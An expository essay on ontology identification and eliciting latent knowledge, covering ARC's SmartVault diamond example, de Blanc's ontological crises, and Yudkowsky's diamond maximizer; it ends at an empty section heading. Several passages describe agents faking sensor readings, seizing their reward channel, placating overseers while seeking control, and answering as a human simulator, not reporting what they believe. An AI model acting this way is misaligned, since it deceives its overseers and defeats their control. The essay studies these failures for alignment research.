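# From ontology identification to the choice between translating a model's beliefs and simulating a human

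## World-models, human concepts and the gap between them

Ontology identification is the problem of finding human concepts inside an AI system's own model of the world. Suppose someone wants a machine to guard a diamond. The person has a concept of the diamond being in the room. The machine has learned from a lot of sensor data to predict its next sensor readings. Something in what it learned may well correspond to the diamond being in the room, but nobody has labeled it. Until someone finds it, neither the instruction "keep the diamond in the room" nor the question "is the diamond in the room?" refers to anything definite inside the machine.

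Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the related problem of training a system to report what it knows about the world, including things that the people asking cannot check. Ontology identification came out of work on what an artificial agent should aim at, while ELK came out of work on how to train machine-learning models.

### Terms

In AI research, an ontology is the set of things and properties that a person or machine uses to represent the world. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists.) A chemist's ontology includes atoms and bonds, a jeweller's includes carats and flaws, and both can describe the same stone. A world-model is the internal structure a system uses to represent the world and predict what it will observe. It includes an ontology and some account of how the things in it affect one another.

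Observations are the data that reach a system through its sensors, such as the pixels from a camera. A latent variable is a quantity in a world-model that the system infers and never observes directly. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines this distinction with causal diagrams, in which an arrow into a decision represents information the agent has when it decides. Variables with such an arrow are observable for that decision, and all others are latent. Whether a variable is latent therefore depends on the agent and the time. The paper's example is Neptune, whose existence astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. The planet stayed latent for all of them until Johann Galle observed it through a telescope in September 1846, which adds one arrow into Galle's decision in the diagram. In ELK, "latent" means latent for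 the person who asks the question. The machine may have a better sensor than that person, or it may infer more from the same data. For example, a drone's operator can receive every point that the laser scanner records and still be unable to recognize any shapes in them.

A predictor is a trained model that forecasts observations. The standard example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research group. It describes the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and actuators that protects a diamond. The SmartVault's predictor takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show if the system carries out those actions. People judge which predicted videos look good, another model learns to imitate their judgments, and a search procedure picks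 the actions whose predicted video scores best.

A utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, higher for better ones, and the agent picks the action with the highest expected number. A programmer can define the function on states of the world as the agent's world-model represents them, or on the agent's observations alone.

"Know" and "believe" are shorthand throughout this literature. Friedl and colleagues, who point out that philosophers have no agreed theory of knowledge, represent an agent's beliefs as a causal model of the world. In this sense, a system believes that the diamond is gone if its world-model assigns that a high probability.

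### A Bayes net with four nodes

Christiano and colleagues reason mostly about an imaginary predictor that works by inference in a Bayes net. A Bayes net is a diagram of variables joined by arrows that never form a loop. Each variable has a table of probabilities, which depend only on the variables whose arrows point into it. They admit that real neural networks are messier, but argue that a method for eliciting knowledge should at least work in this simple case.

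The net below is an illustration with invented numbers. Its four yes-or-no variables describe one night in a room with a diamond and a camera.

- Robbery has a probability of 0.1.
- Diamond present depends on robbery. On a quiet night the diamond stays where it is. Robbers fail to get it 20 percent of the time.
- Tampering also depends on robbery. Half of all robbers put a photograph of the diamond in front of the lens, whether or not they then get the stone, and nobody else does.
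- Picture depends on the diamond and on tampering. After tampering the picture always shows a diamond. Otherwise it shows a diamond exactly when there is one.

The picture is the only observation, and the other three variables are latent. Multiplying along the arrows gives the probability of every combination that can occur:

| Robbery | Diamond present | Tampering | Picture shows a diamond | Probability |
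|---|---|---|---|---|
| no | yes | no | yes | 0.90 |
| yes | yes | no | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| yes | yes | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01 |
| yes | no | yes | yes | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |
| yes | no | no | no | 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04 |

Before anyone looks at the picture, the probability that the diamond is there is 0.90 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.92. The picture then shows a diamond, which rules out the last row. The remaining four rows add up to 0.96, and the rows where the diamond is present still add up to 0.92, so the new probability is 0.92 / 0.96, or about 96 percent. The picture is only weak evidence because it would still show a diamond after the theft that matters most.

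The strength of the picture as evidence depends on how many of the robbers tampered with it. If none did, a picture of a diamond would make it certain that the diamond was there. If all of them did, the picture would show a diamond every night, and the probability that the diamond was there would stay at 92 percent. The viewer couldn't tell from the picture alone which was the case.

Suppose next that a machine receives the same picture and has also worked out, perhaps from a flicker in the camera's power supply, that somebody tampered. Only two rows are consistent with this information, with probabilities 0.01 and 0.04, so the machine's world-model puts the chance that the diamond is there at 0.01 / 0.05, or 20 percent. A person with only the picture should be 96 percent confident that it is there, and this difference is the latent knowledge that ELK is about.

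There is good reason to expect a predictor to carry such information, even though it was trained only to forecast pictures. If it correctly forecasts that the camera will show a diamond because a robber is going to interfere with the camera, then, Christiano and colleagues argue, the interference must figure somehow in what it has inferred. With four yes-or-no variables, a person can work through the inference by listing all sixteen combinations, most of which are impossible here, but each further variable doubles the number. Drawing a random night from a large net is easy, by starting at the top and following the arrows down. Working backwards from an observation to its causes can be extremely hard, and a realistic system would have to approximate.

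### The fact and its appearance

"The diamond is present" and "the picture shows a diamond" are two different variables. They usually agree, and a machine can check only the picture, so it is tempting to use the picture in place of the diamond.

Suppose the machine in the illustration can choose between two plans. It can reinforce the door, which lowers the chance of a robbery from 0.1 to 0.05, or tape a photograph of the diamond over the lens, which leaves that chance unchanged. With the stronger door, the diamond is still there in the morning with probability 0.96, and the picture shows a diamond with probability 0.98. With the photograph, these probabilities are 0.92 and 1. An agent whose utility function rewards the diamond's presence reinforces the door, while one whose utility function rewards the picture tapes up the photograph. The second agent makes no error of inference, since it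 agrees with the first on every probability. It chooses the photograph only because its utility function refers to the picture instead of the diamond.

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made this argument in general form in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (2015). He argues that an agent that gets reward only when smiling faces appear on its video input, and that is good at getting reward, will very likely put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there. Having people hand out the reward doesn't remove the difficulty, because the agent then has a reason to gain control over the people or the channel through which they reward it. A goal stated over observations does what its author wanted only as long as achieving the real thing is the easiest way to produce the right observations, and Soares thinks this is nearly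 impossible to guarantee. He cites an experiment, published by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell in 2002, in which an evolutionary search meant to design an oscillating circuit produced a radio that amplified oscillating signals from nearby computers.

The obvious reply is to install more sensors. Several cameras could watch one another, and a guard could walk in and look. Christiano and colleagues think such precautions sensible but do not want to rely on them. Sufficiently elaborate plans might get round any fixed set of sensors, and there is something unstable about adding cameras to protect a diamond from the very system that is supposed to be guarding it. They also list the ways in which footage of safe and happy people could come about without there being any:

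- the data may not come from the camera at all;
- the camera may point at a moving picture;
- the figures may be automata, or actors trained to look happy;
- the people may be the original ones, with tiny computers controlling some of their neurons.

Each additional sensor rules out some of these histories, but not all of them. Christiano and colleagues want a question-answering system to distinguish the ordinary history from all the others. It doesn't need to explain in detail what happened instead.

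The same problem arises with questions as with goals. Friedl and colleagues imagine an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's reports. The station's wind gauge then jams, so every report reads "no wind". If the developers grade the AI's answers against those reports, they will mark "no wind" as correct even in a gale. If they grade against a different station, a capable system has to infer the wind from its own station's other measurements, or from how windy the place usually is. But when no instrument records something, such as sunshine, the developers can grade answers about it only against their own conclusions. In the vault, a person who believes the camera's picture will mark "yes, the diamond is there" as correct even on nights when the photograph is over the lens.

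### Why nobody can simply point at the right node

The problem looks easy to solve in the illustration because the person who drew it labeled one node "diamond present". A designer can write the utility function over that node and read the answers to questions off it. Training, however, gives a predictor whatever internal variables help it forecast, and these are unlabeled. Some could be as high-level as whether the diamond is in the room, and others as low-level as the voltage on a particular wire. There may also be no single variable that corresponds to the diamond, with the information spread over thousands of variables instead.

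Good predictions do not determine which latent variables a model uses. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) start from two agents who assign the same probabilities to every observation they share but use different latent variables, a kind of indeterminacy they trace to the philosopher W. V. Quine. For example, a model cruder than the four-node net, with no diamond in it, could specify only that the picture shows a diamond on 96 nights in 100. It would predict a single night's picture equally well. Longer and richer records would rule out this model, since it could not explain why the diamond, once gone, stays gone, but they would not necessarily rule out every rival.

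We don't yet know how wide the gap is in practice. Wentworth and Lorell themselves think that concepts largely converge. Babies learn a word from a handful of examples, which suggests that they already had most of the candidate meanings sorted out. Neural networks seem to contain a good deal of interpretable structure, and different networks seem to develop similar internal representations. But Wentworth and Lorell see no guarantee that concepts will converge. Christiano and colleagues are warier. They grant that large language models may mostly use human concepts, but consider it just as possible that some of their computation is quite alien and has no short explanation.

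### The two questions

The older question is how an agent's goal can refer to the right things in its world-model, especially one it learned for itself or has since replaced. The newer question is whether a model trained to answer questions reports its own beliefs or a human's.

Peter de Blanc, at the institute later named MIRI, posed the older question, about ontology identification, in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (May 2011). Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu posed the newer question, about the choice between translating a model's beliefs and simulating a human, in ARC's December 2021 report.

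In the vault example, both questions require the same missing map from the predictor's internal variables to the human concept "the diamond is in the room". Someone who had the map could use it either to write a utility function or to answer questions. When ARC announced its report, it described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's, and called this closely related to ontology identification.

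The newer question is whether a system has learned to translate its own world-model into human terms or to work out what a person would conclude from the picture. When the picture shows a diamond but the system has inferred tampering, a translating system would answer that the diamond is probably gone, while one that simulates a person would answer that it is there. On quiet nights, which are nine in ten, both give the same answer. If the people who supply the training examples use only nights they fully understand, nothing in those examples distinguishes the two systems.

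## Goals written in a model the agent has replaced

A programmer building a machine to guard a diamond could start with a world-model simple enough to read, write the utility function over its states, and let the machine improve the model afterwards. The goal refers to the right thing at first, but it may no longer refer to anything once the machine has replaced the model. De Blanc called this an ontological crisis. The agent's goal is written in terms of an ontology it no longer uses, and the agent cannot plan until it has worked out what the goal means in the new one (a step also known as utility rebinding). Christiano and colleagues call his 2011 paper the first write-up of ontology identification they know of.

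LessWrong also applies the term *ontological crisis* to people, such as a believer who loses faith in God and with it the basis for many of her goals. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016), a philosophy thesis from the University of Tartu, similarly describes a Christian who helps the poor because the Bible tells her to. She may go on helping them after she stops believing, but she has to find other grounds for it. She is also free to drop the goal, whereas the programmers of an artificial agent want it to keep the goal they gave it.

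De Blanc's example is an agent that models the world with classical physics. Its goal is to keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which it computes from the movement of atoms. Its programmers then give it a quantum ontology, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all, so the old formula has nothing to apply to.

### Which agents have such crises

An ontological crisis can occur only if the agent's utility function is defined on the states or objects in its ontology and that ontology can change. A designer can avoid the crisis by removing either condition.

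An agent with a fixed ontology never has to translate its goal, but de Blanc thinks it would not be very powerful, since it could never learn that the world differs from its designers' picture of it. The alternative is to define utility on the agent's percepts, because the set of possible percept sequences stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about the world. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, works this way and tries to maximize the number arriving on its reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because such an agent may manipulate its reward signal, as with the photograph over the lens. He therefore wants an agent that cares about the world and can also revise its ideas about it.

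Pärnpuu adds that the problem grows as an agent becomes more autonomous and better at learning. He writes that it was not yet a practical problem in 2016, because programmers could design the representation themselves or adjust it by hand. Those methods stop working when an agent learns things that its programmers neither foresaw nor understand.

He also reproduces Stuart Armstrong's ranking of the ways a crisis can go wrong, which implies that a nearly correct translation can be worse than a complete failure. An agent that can no longer make sense of the world poses no danger, and an agent whose new utility function depends only on things it can't influence poses little. Armstrong considers the most dangerous case to be a new utility function that is the old one plus a lot of noise, because people would find the change hard to detect.

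### The map between two models

De Blanc imagines that, before anyone switches the agent on, a programmer would define its utility function on one comprehensible ontology and a procedure would translate it to every other ontology the agent might adopt. To work out the procedure, he considers only two ontologies, the old O₀ and the new O₁, and assumes that both are finite-state models.

A finite-state model has a finite number of hidden states. At each time step it takes in the agent's action, moves to a new hidden state, and produces a sensor reading. The probabilities for the next state depend on the current state and the action, and those for the reading depend only on the state the model is in. A model with n states consists of one n × n transition matrix T for each action and one output matrix A. Each column of T lists the probabilities of the next states from one starting state, and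 each column of A lists the probabilities of the readings in one state. The two models share the same actions and readings because these belong to the agent's body.

The utility function U is defined only on old states, so the translation has to run from new to old. De Blanc looks for a map φ that takes each new state to a probability distribution over old ones. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If φ gives probability 0.7 to an old state worth 1 and probability 0.3 to an old state worth 0, the new state is worth 0.7. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a later version of this relation for linear translations, in which the transpose of the matrix that translates descriptions from one ontology into another translates values in the opposite direction. Because the new utilities are averages,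 no new state can be worth more than the best old one, even if the agent discovers something better than anything in its old model.

De Blanc places three requirements on φ:

1. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, and the labels on the states should make no difference.
2. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they have the same structure under different labels, φ should be an isomorphism, that is, a one-to-one matching that preserves the structure.
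3. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be an isomorphism.

He justifies the last requirement by arguing that both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore resemble the other. This is the weakest step in the argument, given the indeterminacy that Wentworth and Lorell describe.

### Matching states by their behavior

To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc borrows bisimulation from computer science. Milner and Park invented it around 1980 for the theory of concurrent processes, according to *A Kernel Perspective on Behavioural Metrics for Markov Decision Processes* (2023), and Larsen and Skou published a probabilistic version in 1991. Two states are equivalent if nobody could tell them apart by what happens from then on. *Design and Optimisation of the FlyFast Front-end for Attribute-based Coordination* (2017) requires equivalent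 states to have the same label and the same probability of moving into each class of equivalent states.

De Blanc needs a version that works between two models and allows approximate matches. He adds a second map from old states to new ones, which he writes φ⁻¹ although it need not be a true inverse, and asks how well each model can stand in for the other. This gives four comparisons:

- For each action, compare T₁ with φ⁻¹T₀φ. Read from right to left, the product takes a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of the action there, and translates the result back.
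- For each action, compare T₀ with φT₁φ⁻¹, which does the same in the other direction.
- Compare A₁ with A₀φ, the sensor readings that the old model predicts for each new state.
- Compare A₀ with A₁φ⁻¹, the readings that the new model predicts for each old state.

Observations thus count directly, alongside the transitions. (The formula printed in the paper puts both maps around the output matrices too, but the dimensions of those products do not match in general. The text just before it gives the form above.)

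Each comparison uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If outcome i has probability pᵢ in the true distribution and qᵢ in the approximation, the divergence is the sum over all outcomes of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). It is zero when the two distributions agree and infinite when the approximation gives zero probability to something that can happen. Suppose a camera shows a diamond with probability 0.99, but the approximation gives that outcome a probability of 0.01. The divergence is 0.99 × ln 99 + 0.01 × ln(1/99), or about 4.5. De Blanc treats the columns of T and A as the true distributions, sums the divergences over all columns, and looks for the pair of maps with the smallest total.

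In an early LessWrong discussion, *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, one commenter thought that replacing an ontology raised so many hard philosophical problems that looking for an algorithm was at least premature. Another asked why de Blanc had chosen the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which depends on the order of the two distributions. The paper specifies the order but doesn't explain why it uses this measure rather than another. Under this measure, a single impossible prediction outweighs any number of slightly inaccurate ones.

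### The corridor

De Blanc ran the method on one example. An agent believes it stands in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and a step into the end wall leaves it where it is. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns the corridor has five locations.

De Blanc searched for the two maps by hill-climbing, which starts from random values and makes changes as long as they improve the score. The program found several local optima, so he took the best of ten runs. The resulting φ sends the two ends of the new corridor to the two ends of the old one, and the second and fourth locations to the old second and third. It splits the new middle location almost evenly, with probability 0.503 for the old second location and 0.496 for the old third. The resulting utility function is 1 at the right end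 and 0 everywhere else, which he thought intuitively correct. He had considered one other answer barely plausible, that the agent might stand one step short of the end because the corridor had turned out longer than expected.

He also observed that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This holds for the old states, which all return to themselves with a probability of at least 0.85, but less well for the new ones, since the middle location returns to itself with a probability of only 0.276.

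The test was easy because the agent's sensors could identify its goal. Only one location in each corridor produces the reading "right end", so comparing sensor readings is enough to match those two locations. If the goal had been to stand in the old second location, which looks the same as the third, the same φ would have given utility 1 to the new second location and 0.503 to the middle one. It isn't obvious whether the agent's programmers would have wanted that.

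De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, says it is intractable for large ontologies, and hopes it will prompt others to find better methods. It covers only finite-state models, so it doesn't work for the agent with the quantum ontology. He leaves open what to do when the agent's sensors or motors change, or when the models are continuous or use time steps of different lengths. He also wonders whether to separate uncertainty about which model is correct from uncertainty about the state of the world within a model. A programmer might instead write down a single model, give utilities for some of its states, and have the agent generalize to the rest. De Blanc also suggests finding out how people get through their own ontological crises.

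### A photograph over the lens

Christiano and colleagues object to the criterion itself in a footnote. They argue that if someone tampers with the sensors so that state X looks to a human like state Y, the criterion is best met by a map that sends X to Y, because this map exactly reproduces the dynamics the human expects. The right translation of X would be "a situation where the sensors look like Y".

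A small invented example can test this. The old model has two states, *here* and *gone*, and the agent's utility function gives 1 to *here* and 0 to *gone*. The new model has three:

- *present*: the diamond is in the room;
- *absent*: it is not, and the camera shows an empty room;
- *faked*: it is not, but a photograph over the lens makes the camera show a diamond.

In both models the camera misreads 1 time in 100, and the only action is to wait, which changes nothing. *Present* should map to *here*, and *absent* to *gone*. *Faked* should also map to *gone*, since there is no diamond. The table compares this correct map with one that maps *faked* to *here*. When two new states map to the same old state, the return map φ⁻¹ splits the old state evenly between them.

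| Comparison | *Faked* to *gone* (correct) | *Faked* to *here* (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| New camera readings, predicted from the old model | 4.50 | 0 |
| New transitions, predicted through the old model | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| Old camera readings, predicted from the new model | 0.64 | 0 |
| Old transitions, predicted through the new model | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 6.53 | 1.39 |

The transitions don't help to choose between the maps. Each map merges two new states, and translating either one into the old model and back gives the right answer only half the time, which adds ln 2 to the total for each state. The camera readings account for the whole difference between the maps' totals. A better split in the return map lowers the correct map's total only to about 6.4. If the camera never misread, that total would be infinite. The lowest total that any pair of maps could reach would then be 1.39, and only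 maps that send *faked* to *here* with certainty would reach it.

The objection therefore holds in this example. The winning map gives *faked* a utility of 1, the same as *present*, so the agent has no reason to prefer guarding the diamond to taping up a photograph. Exact bisimulation would also merge the two states, since they produce the same pictures and waiting changes neither. A person judging from the picture would make the same mistake, and so does ARC's later human simulator.

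The result holds only if the agent has no way to expose the photograph. Suppose it can also wipe the lens, which turns *faked* into *absent* in the new model and changes nothing in the old one. The wrong map in the table now rules out what happens when the agent wipes a covered lens, so its score becomes infinite. The correct map scores about 7.0 with the best return map, but it still doesn't win, because some compromises score lower. One sends *faked* to *here* with probability two thirds and to *gone* with probability one third, and scores 4.2 if the return map splits *here* three to one between *present* and *faked*. An agent using this compromise would value a photograph at two thirds of a diamond. Each further action that exposes the photograph adds a penalty for treating *faked* as *here*, while the camera's penalty for treating it as *gone* stays the same.

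The two-state model is arguably unfair to the method, because it has no state for a covered lens, a concept humans do have. Suppose the old model has all three states as well. The two models are now identical, and matching each state with its namesake scores zero, the best possible score. But if the agent can only wait, the map that swaps *present* and *faked* also scores zero, since the two states look and behave alike. De Blanc's first requirement forbids any use of labels, so the criterion cannot choose between the two maps, and the agent may end up pursuing the photograph. Once the agent can wipe the lens, only the correct map scores zero.

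If the old model is rich enough, the method can handle tampering that some action would expose. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works even when people cannot detect the tampering. They add that their objection would probably not surprise de Blanc, who never claimed to solve the worst case.

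## Finding diamonds inside an arbitrary predictor

De Blanc's method compares two models that each consist of a list of states and some tables of probabilities. A more general learner could adopt any computer program that forecasts its sensor readings, and such a program need not contain a list of states. In 2015 two researchers at MIRI asked how a goal could refer to things in the world when the world-model may be any program. Soares discussed this in the last part of his report, which MIRI announced that January in *New report* (2015). Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, wrote about it at greater length on Arbital, a website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment. Both used the example goal of making as much diamond as possible.

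### Why diamond

Yudkowsky (2015), in *Diamond maximizer*, asks for a program that would produce about as much diamond as is physically possible if run on an impossibly large but finite computer. He chose diamond because physics seems to define it exactly. A carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons and any number of neutrons, and it counts as diamond while it is covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The utility of a history of the universe is the time each carbon atom spends as diamond, measured by that atom's own clock and added up over all carbon atoms.

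An early version of this definition asked for three neighbors instead of four, until a reader named Malcolm Ocean questioned it. Carbon atoms in graphite have three neighbors, so a machine that maximized the early version would have filled the universe with graphite. The corrected version also counts the central atom in a molecule of neopentane, a gas, as diamond. A machine would still do better by making a crystal, where nearly every atom counts.

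Human values are complicated and nobody can write them all down, which may be one reason it is hard to tell a machine what people want. Making diamonds is a much simpler goal. If nobody can specify a program that does that either, even with unlimited computing power, the complexity of human values can't be the whole difficulty.

The set-up also removes problems that come from the machine being part of the world it acts on. Soares illustrates these with a box that holds ten prizes. An agent can take one prize or run a long calculation that cracks the box and yields all ten, but a thermometer in the box destroys the prizes if the agent's hardware gets too hot. Hutter's framework for AIXI cannot represent this game because its environment responds only to the agent's actions, not to the heat the agent gives off while computing them. Yudkowsky avoids such cases by assuming a computer that the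 world can affect only through its sensors. He also assumes that no other agents are around to predict what the machine will do. He calls the result an unreflective diamond maximizer and thinks it plausible that ontology identification is the main remaining difficulty. Paul Christiano commented under the article that he doubted the diamond problem was much easier than the one people really care about.

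### Programs that predict pixels

AIXI considers every computer program that takes in the agent's actions and prints a forecast of its sensor readings and rewards. It discards the programs that have made a wrong forecast and weights the rest by simplicity, halving a program's weight for each additional bit of length. For each possible sequence of actions up to some time limit, AIXI computes the weighted average of the rewards that the remaining programs forecast. It then takes the first action of the sequence with the highest average. No computer could do this, so theorists also study AIXI-tl, a finite variant that considers only programs shorter than *l* bits that run for less than *t* steps.

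AIXI-tl has to run all of these programs, so it needs more than *t* steps itself. Soares points out that an agent like this assigns zero probability to its own existence, because no world it considers is large enough to contain it. Yudkowsky's separate computer avoids this difficulty too.

Written as a formula, the value of an action *a* is the sum, over all remaining programs *p*, of

weight(*p*) × reward(*p*, *a*).

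To turn AIXI-tl into a diamond maximizer, a programmer would replace reward(*p*, *a*) with diamond(*p*, *a*), the amount of diamond that will exist if program *p* describes the world and the agent does *a*. The reward is easy to read because every program has to print it in a fixed format. Programs don't have to print the amount of diamond, though it may be somewhere in their working memory. Each program can use its own format there, and nobody knows a general rule for getting the number of carbon atoms from an arbitrary program.

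In Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, Yudkowsky gives an extreme example of a successful program, one that simulates a large universe in which an advanced civilization evolves and has a reason to predict the agent's next sensor readings. To measure diamond, a function would have to read the program, decode the simulated universe, find the civilization, decode its thoughts and find a concept resembling diamond among them. The civilization would also need to have worked out how much diamond there was in the agent's world. Although nobody expects to meet such a program, the example shows that correct forecasts put very little constraint on how a program produces them.

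Soares encounters the same problem in trying to measure intelligence. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter had proposed a measure that scores an agent by the reward it would collect in every computable environment, with more weight on the simpler ones. Soares wants a measure that counts what the agent achieves in the world instead. The scorer would then have a program that *is* the environment and a complete record of what the agent observed and did, but would still have to find the atoms in the program. So the problem remains even when the correct program is known. Soares finds it plausible that any detailed model of a world with diamonds must have some part that roughly corresponds to atoms, but he expects the correspondence to be convoluted and full of edge cases.

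Apart from the reward, the sensor readings are the only part of each program's output that the programmer can interpret. The programmer could therefore ask for pictures of diamonds, and the agent would supply them, for instance by building a second machine that takes over the webcam and displays them, which is the same problem as the photograph over the lens. Soares thinks punishing the agent for such tricks would work for a time at most, because a sufficiently capable agent would placate people while it looked for a way to take control.

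### A universe made only of atoms

If the problem is that each program can use its own format, a programmer might require them all to use the same one. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who know about atoms but have not yet discovered nuclei. They build AIXI-atomic, a version of AIXI-tl whose only hypotheses are simulated universes of classical atoms. In a companion tutorial, *ontology identification*, these universes hold up to 10¹⁰⁰ particles spread over up to 10⁵⁰ light-years. Every simulation stores each atom as a record with a type number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it is bonded to. A short function can then count diamond by counting each record of type 6 whose list consists of exactly four others of type 6.

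Yudkowsky makes two more assumptions in the programmers' favor, so that only the goal can go wrong. First, they can patch the simulated laws of physics until those laws reproduce everything observed so far, because classical physics makes some obviously false predictions, such as that a hot object should radiate unlimited energy at short wavelengths. Second, each simulated universe contains exactly one supercomputer, with a known rule for converting the simulated light that falls on its webcam into data, so the agent can find itself in every hypothesis.

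AIXI-atomic might still not make diamonds, because the real universe runs on quantum physics, and eventually some experiment will give a result that the patched laws didn't anticipate. According to MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, AIXI's success depends on the assumption that the true world is among its hypotheses. This assumption is false for AIXI-atomic, since no universe on its list has nuclei in it.

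The agent can still predict the experiment, because a universe of classical atoms can contain a computer, built from those atoms, that simulates quantum physics and sends the result to the agent's webcam. Yudkowsky thinks the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence will probably describe an enormous computer of this kind. De Blanc expected an agent with a fixed ontology to be weak. AIXI-atomic has enough computing power to predict its observations despite its fixed ontology, but its goal still goes wrong.

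The goal goes wrong because, on this hypothesis, the diamonds people would recognize exist only as patterns in the giant computer's memory. The function that counts records of type 6 misses them and counts diamond in the outer universe that houses the computer, so AIXI-atomic chooses its actions to increase that amount. Yudkowsky doesn't claim to know what this would look like to us.

Allowing other kinds of universe as hypotheses doesn't help if the old function still does the counting. Suppose the agent can consider quantum universes, but the function returns 0 for them because it finds no records of type 6. The agent gives a probability of 0.999999 to an ordinary quantum universe and 0.000001 to a classical universe with a simulator in it. One plan would produce 10⁴⁰ atoms of diamond in the quantum universe, about a mountain's worth, and none in the classical one. Another would produce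 nothing in the quantum universe but would, on average, add a single atom of diamond to the classical one. The expected utilities are

- first plan: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 0 = 0;
- second plan: 0.999999 × 0 + 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001.

The agent picks the second plan. It would do the same if the function returned 7 for every quantum universe, because that would add the same amount to both sums. Yudkowsky concludes that an agent behaves identically whether it gives a class of worlds no probability or gives all of them the same utility. In either case, nothing that happens in those worlds can affect the agent's choices. Under its world-model, this agent is almost certain of quantum physics, but its decisions all depend on the one-in-a-million chance that quantum physics is a simulation.

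Today's programmers know about quantum mechanics and could write it into the hypotheses, which might prevent this particular failure. Yudkowsky replies that people have known about quantum fields for less than a century and may yet find something more fundamental. Soares adds that reality looked Newtonian to the scientists of earlier centuries, and that a machine meant to go beyond its programmers' science shouldn't have to assume it is correct. Although neither argument shows that physics will change again, both are reasons not to let a design depend on physics staying the same, or at least, as Yudkowsky says, to mark this clearly as an assumption.

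### Utility rebinding

A person who wanted diamonds and then learned nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms had always been nuclei with six protons, and she would go on wanting diamonds. She would not start hoping that the world was a simulation. Yudkowsky calls getting a machine to do the same the utility rebinding problem, and he wrote on Arbital that nobody had even a candidate formula for it.

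That is a little too strong, since de Blanc proposed one in 2011, though it would be no use for a universe of 10¹⁰⁰ particles. Soares cites de Blanc's paper as a preliminary examination and calls the problem open.

People don't always rebind smoothly either. In Yudkowsky's example, someone who reads that only atoms and the void are real may wonder where this leaves love, free will or even other people. Yudkowsky explains that human desires evolved alongside particular mental representations, such as the one we use for other people, and respond to them. Picturing a friend as a cloud of atoms doesn't trigger those desires. The reader therefore concludes that reality is meaningless, much as a function that recognizes only fundamental carbon assigns no value to a diamond made from protons and neutrons.

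One of Yudkowsky's proposals is to describe the object by its structure and search each new model for something that fits. For carbon, the program would look for a thing made of six smaller things of one kind, six of a second kind and six of a third, linked to four similar things arranged in a tetrahedron. This only works if the programmers understand the model's format well enough to search it, so he also considers restricting the hypotheses to a language in which "diamond" would be a natural category. *Finding gliders in the game of life*, later published by the Alignment Research Center, tries a related idea in a much simpler world. Finding gliders, which are small patterns that travel across a grid of cells, stands in for finding a strawberry in a model of quantum field theory.

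A structural description helps programmers who know what carbon consists of but can't find carbon in the machine's model. The builders of AIXI-atomic don't know that carbon has parts, so they could at most describe the tetrahedral arrangement of its atoms in diamond, which crystals of silicon and germanium also have.

### Before any new physics

Yudkowsky expects the problem to arise long before a machine overturns physics, which is sooner than AIXI-atomic might suggest, because no real computer could represent everything atom by atom. In principle, a practical machine's world-model would treat an airplane as a collection of atoms, but the machine would calculate with wings for aerodynamics, atoms for chemistry and nuclei for nuclear engineering. He calls such a world-model a multi-level map.

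A machine with a multi-level map has a reason to keep changing it, since a more efficient representation saves computing time. It will probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it learns anything new about what they are. Either discovery can leave a goal defined in terms of something the machine no longer uses.

In the tutorial, a programmer looks for carbon in a machine's model by showing graphite, buckytubes and a diamond to its webcam and noting which parts of the model respond. The machine then reorganizes its model to run faster, and the programmer has to start again. *Ontology identification* describes this as binding a goal to an unknown map, whereas in AIXI-atomic's case the territory is unknown. Yudkowsky presents AIXI-atomic's physics problem first because it is easier to state formally, although he thinks the map problem will arise earlier.

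Only the two kinds of agent that de Blanc had already set aside would avoid the problem: those with a fixed ontology and those whose goals concern only their sensor readings. The argument is convincing within its limits. The problem is worse in a trained network because its variables are unlabeled, whereas Yudkowsky's programmer had at least identified carbon once.

Multi-level maps might also offer a solution. Suppose a machine has an upper-level concept of diamond as a hard, sparkly material, and links it to the lower-level concept of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbors. When the machine discovers nuclei, the map might show how to link carbon atoms to nuclei with six protons. A programmer could then define the goal at the upper level and let the links carry it to the lower levels.

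In 2015, Yudkowsky knew of no proposal for assigning probabilities over maps with several levels, even with unlimited computing power, and thought that a proposal for just two levels would be major progress. The machine would have to be able to fill in the lower level only where needed, and to learn the map from evidence rather than be given it. He suggested half adders, small circuits that add two bits, as a possible test case. For most purposes it is enough to know that the circuit adds, and the individual logic gates matter only when one fails.

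The proposal also assumes that the upper level stays fixed while the lower one changes. This is plausible when the change is a discovery in physics, since our idea of a diamond ring doesn't depend on the structure of the nucleus. It is less plausible when the change is meant to save computing time, because upper-level concepts exist for that purpose and may be the first ones the machine revises.

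### Carbon-14 and chimpanzees

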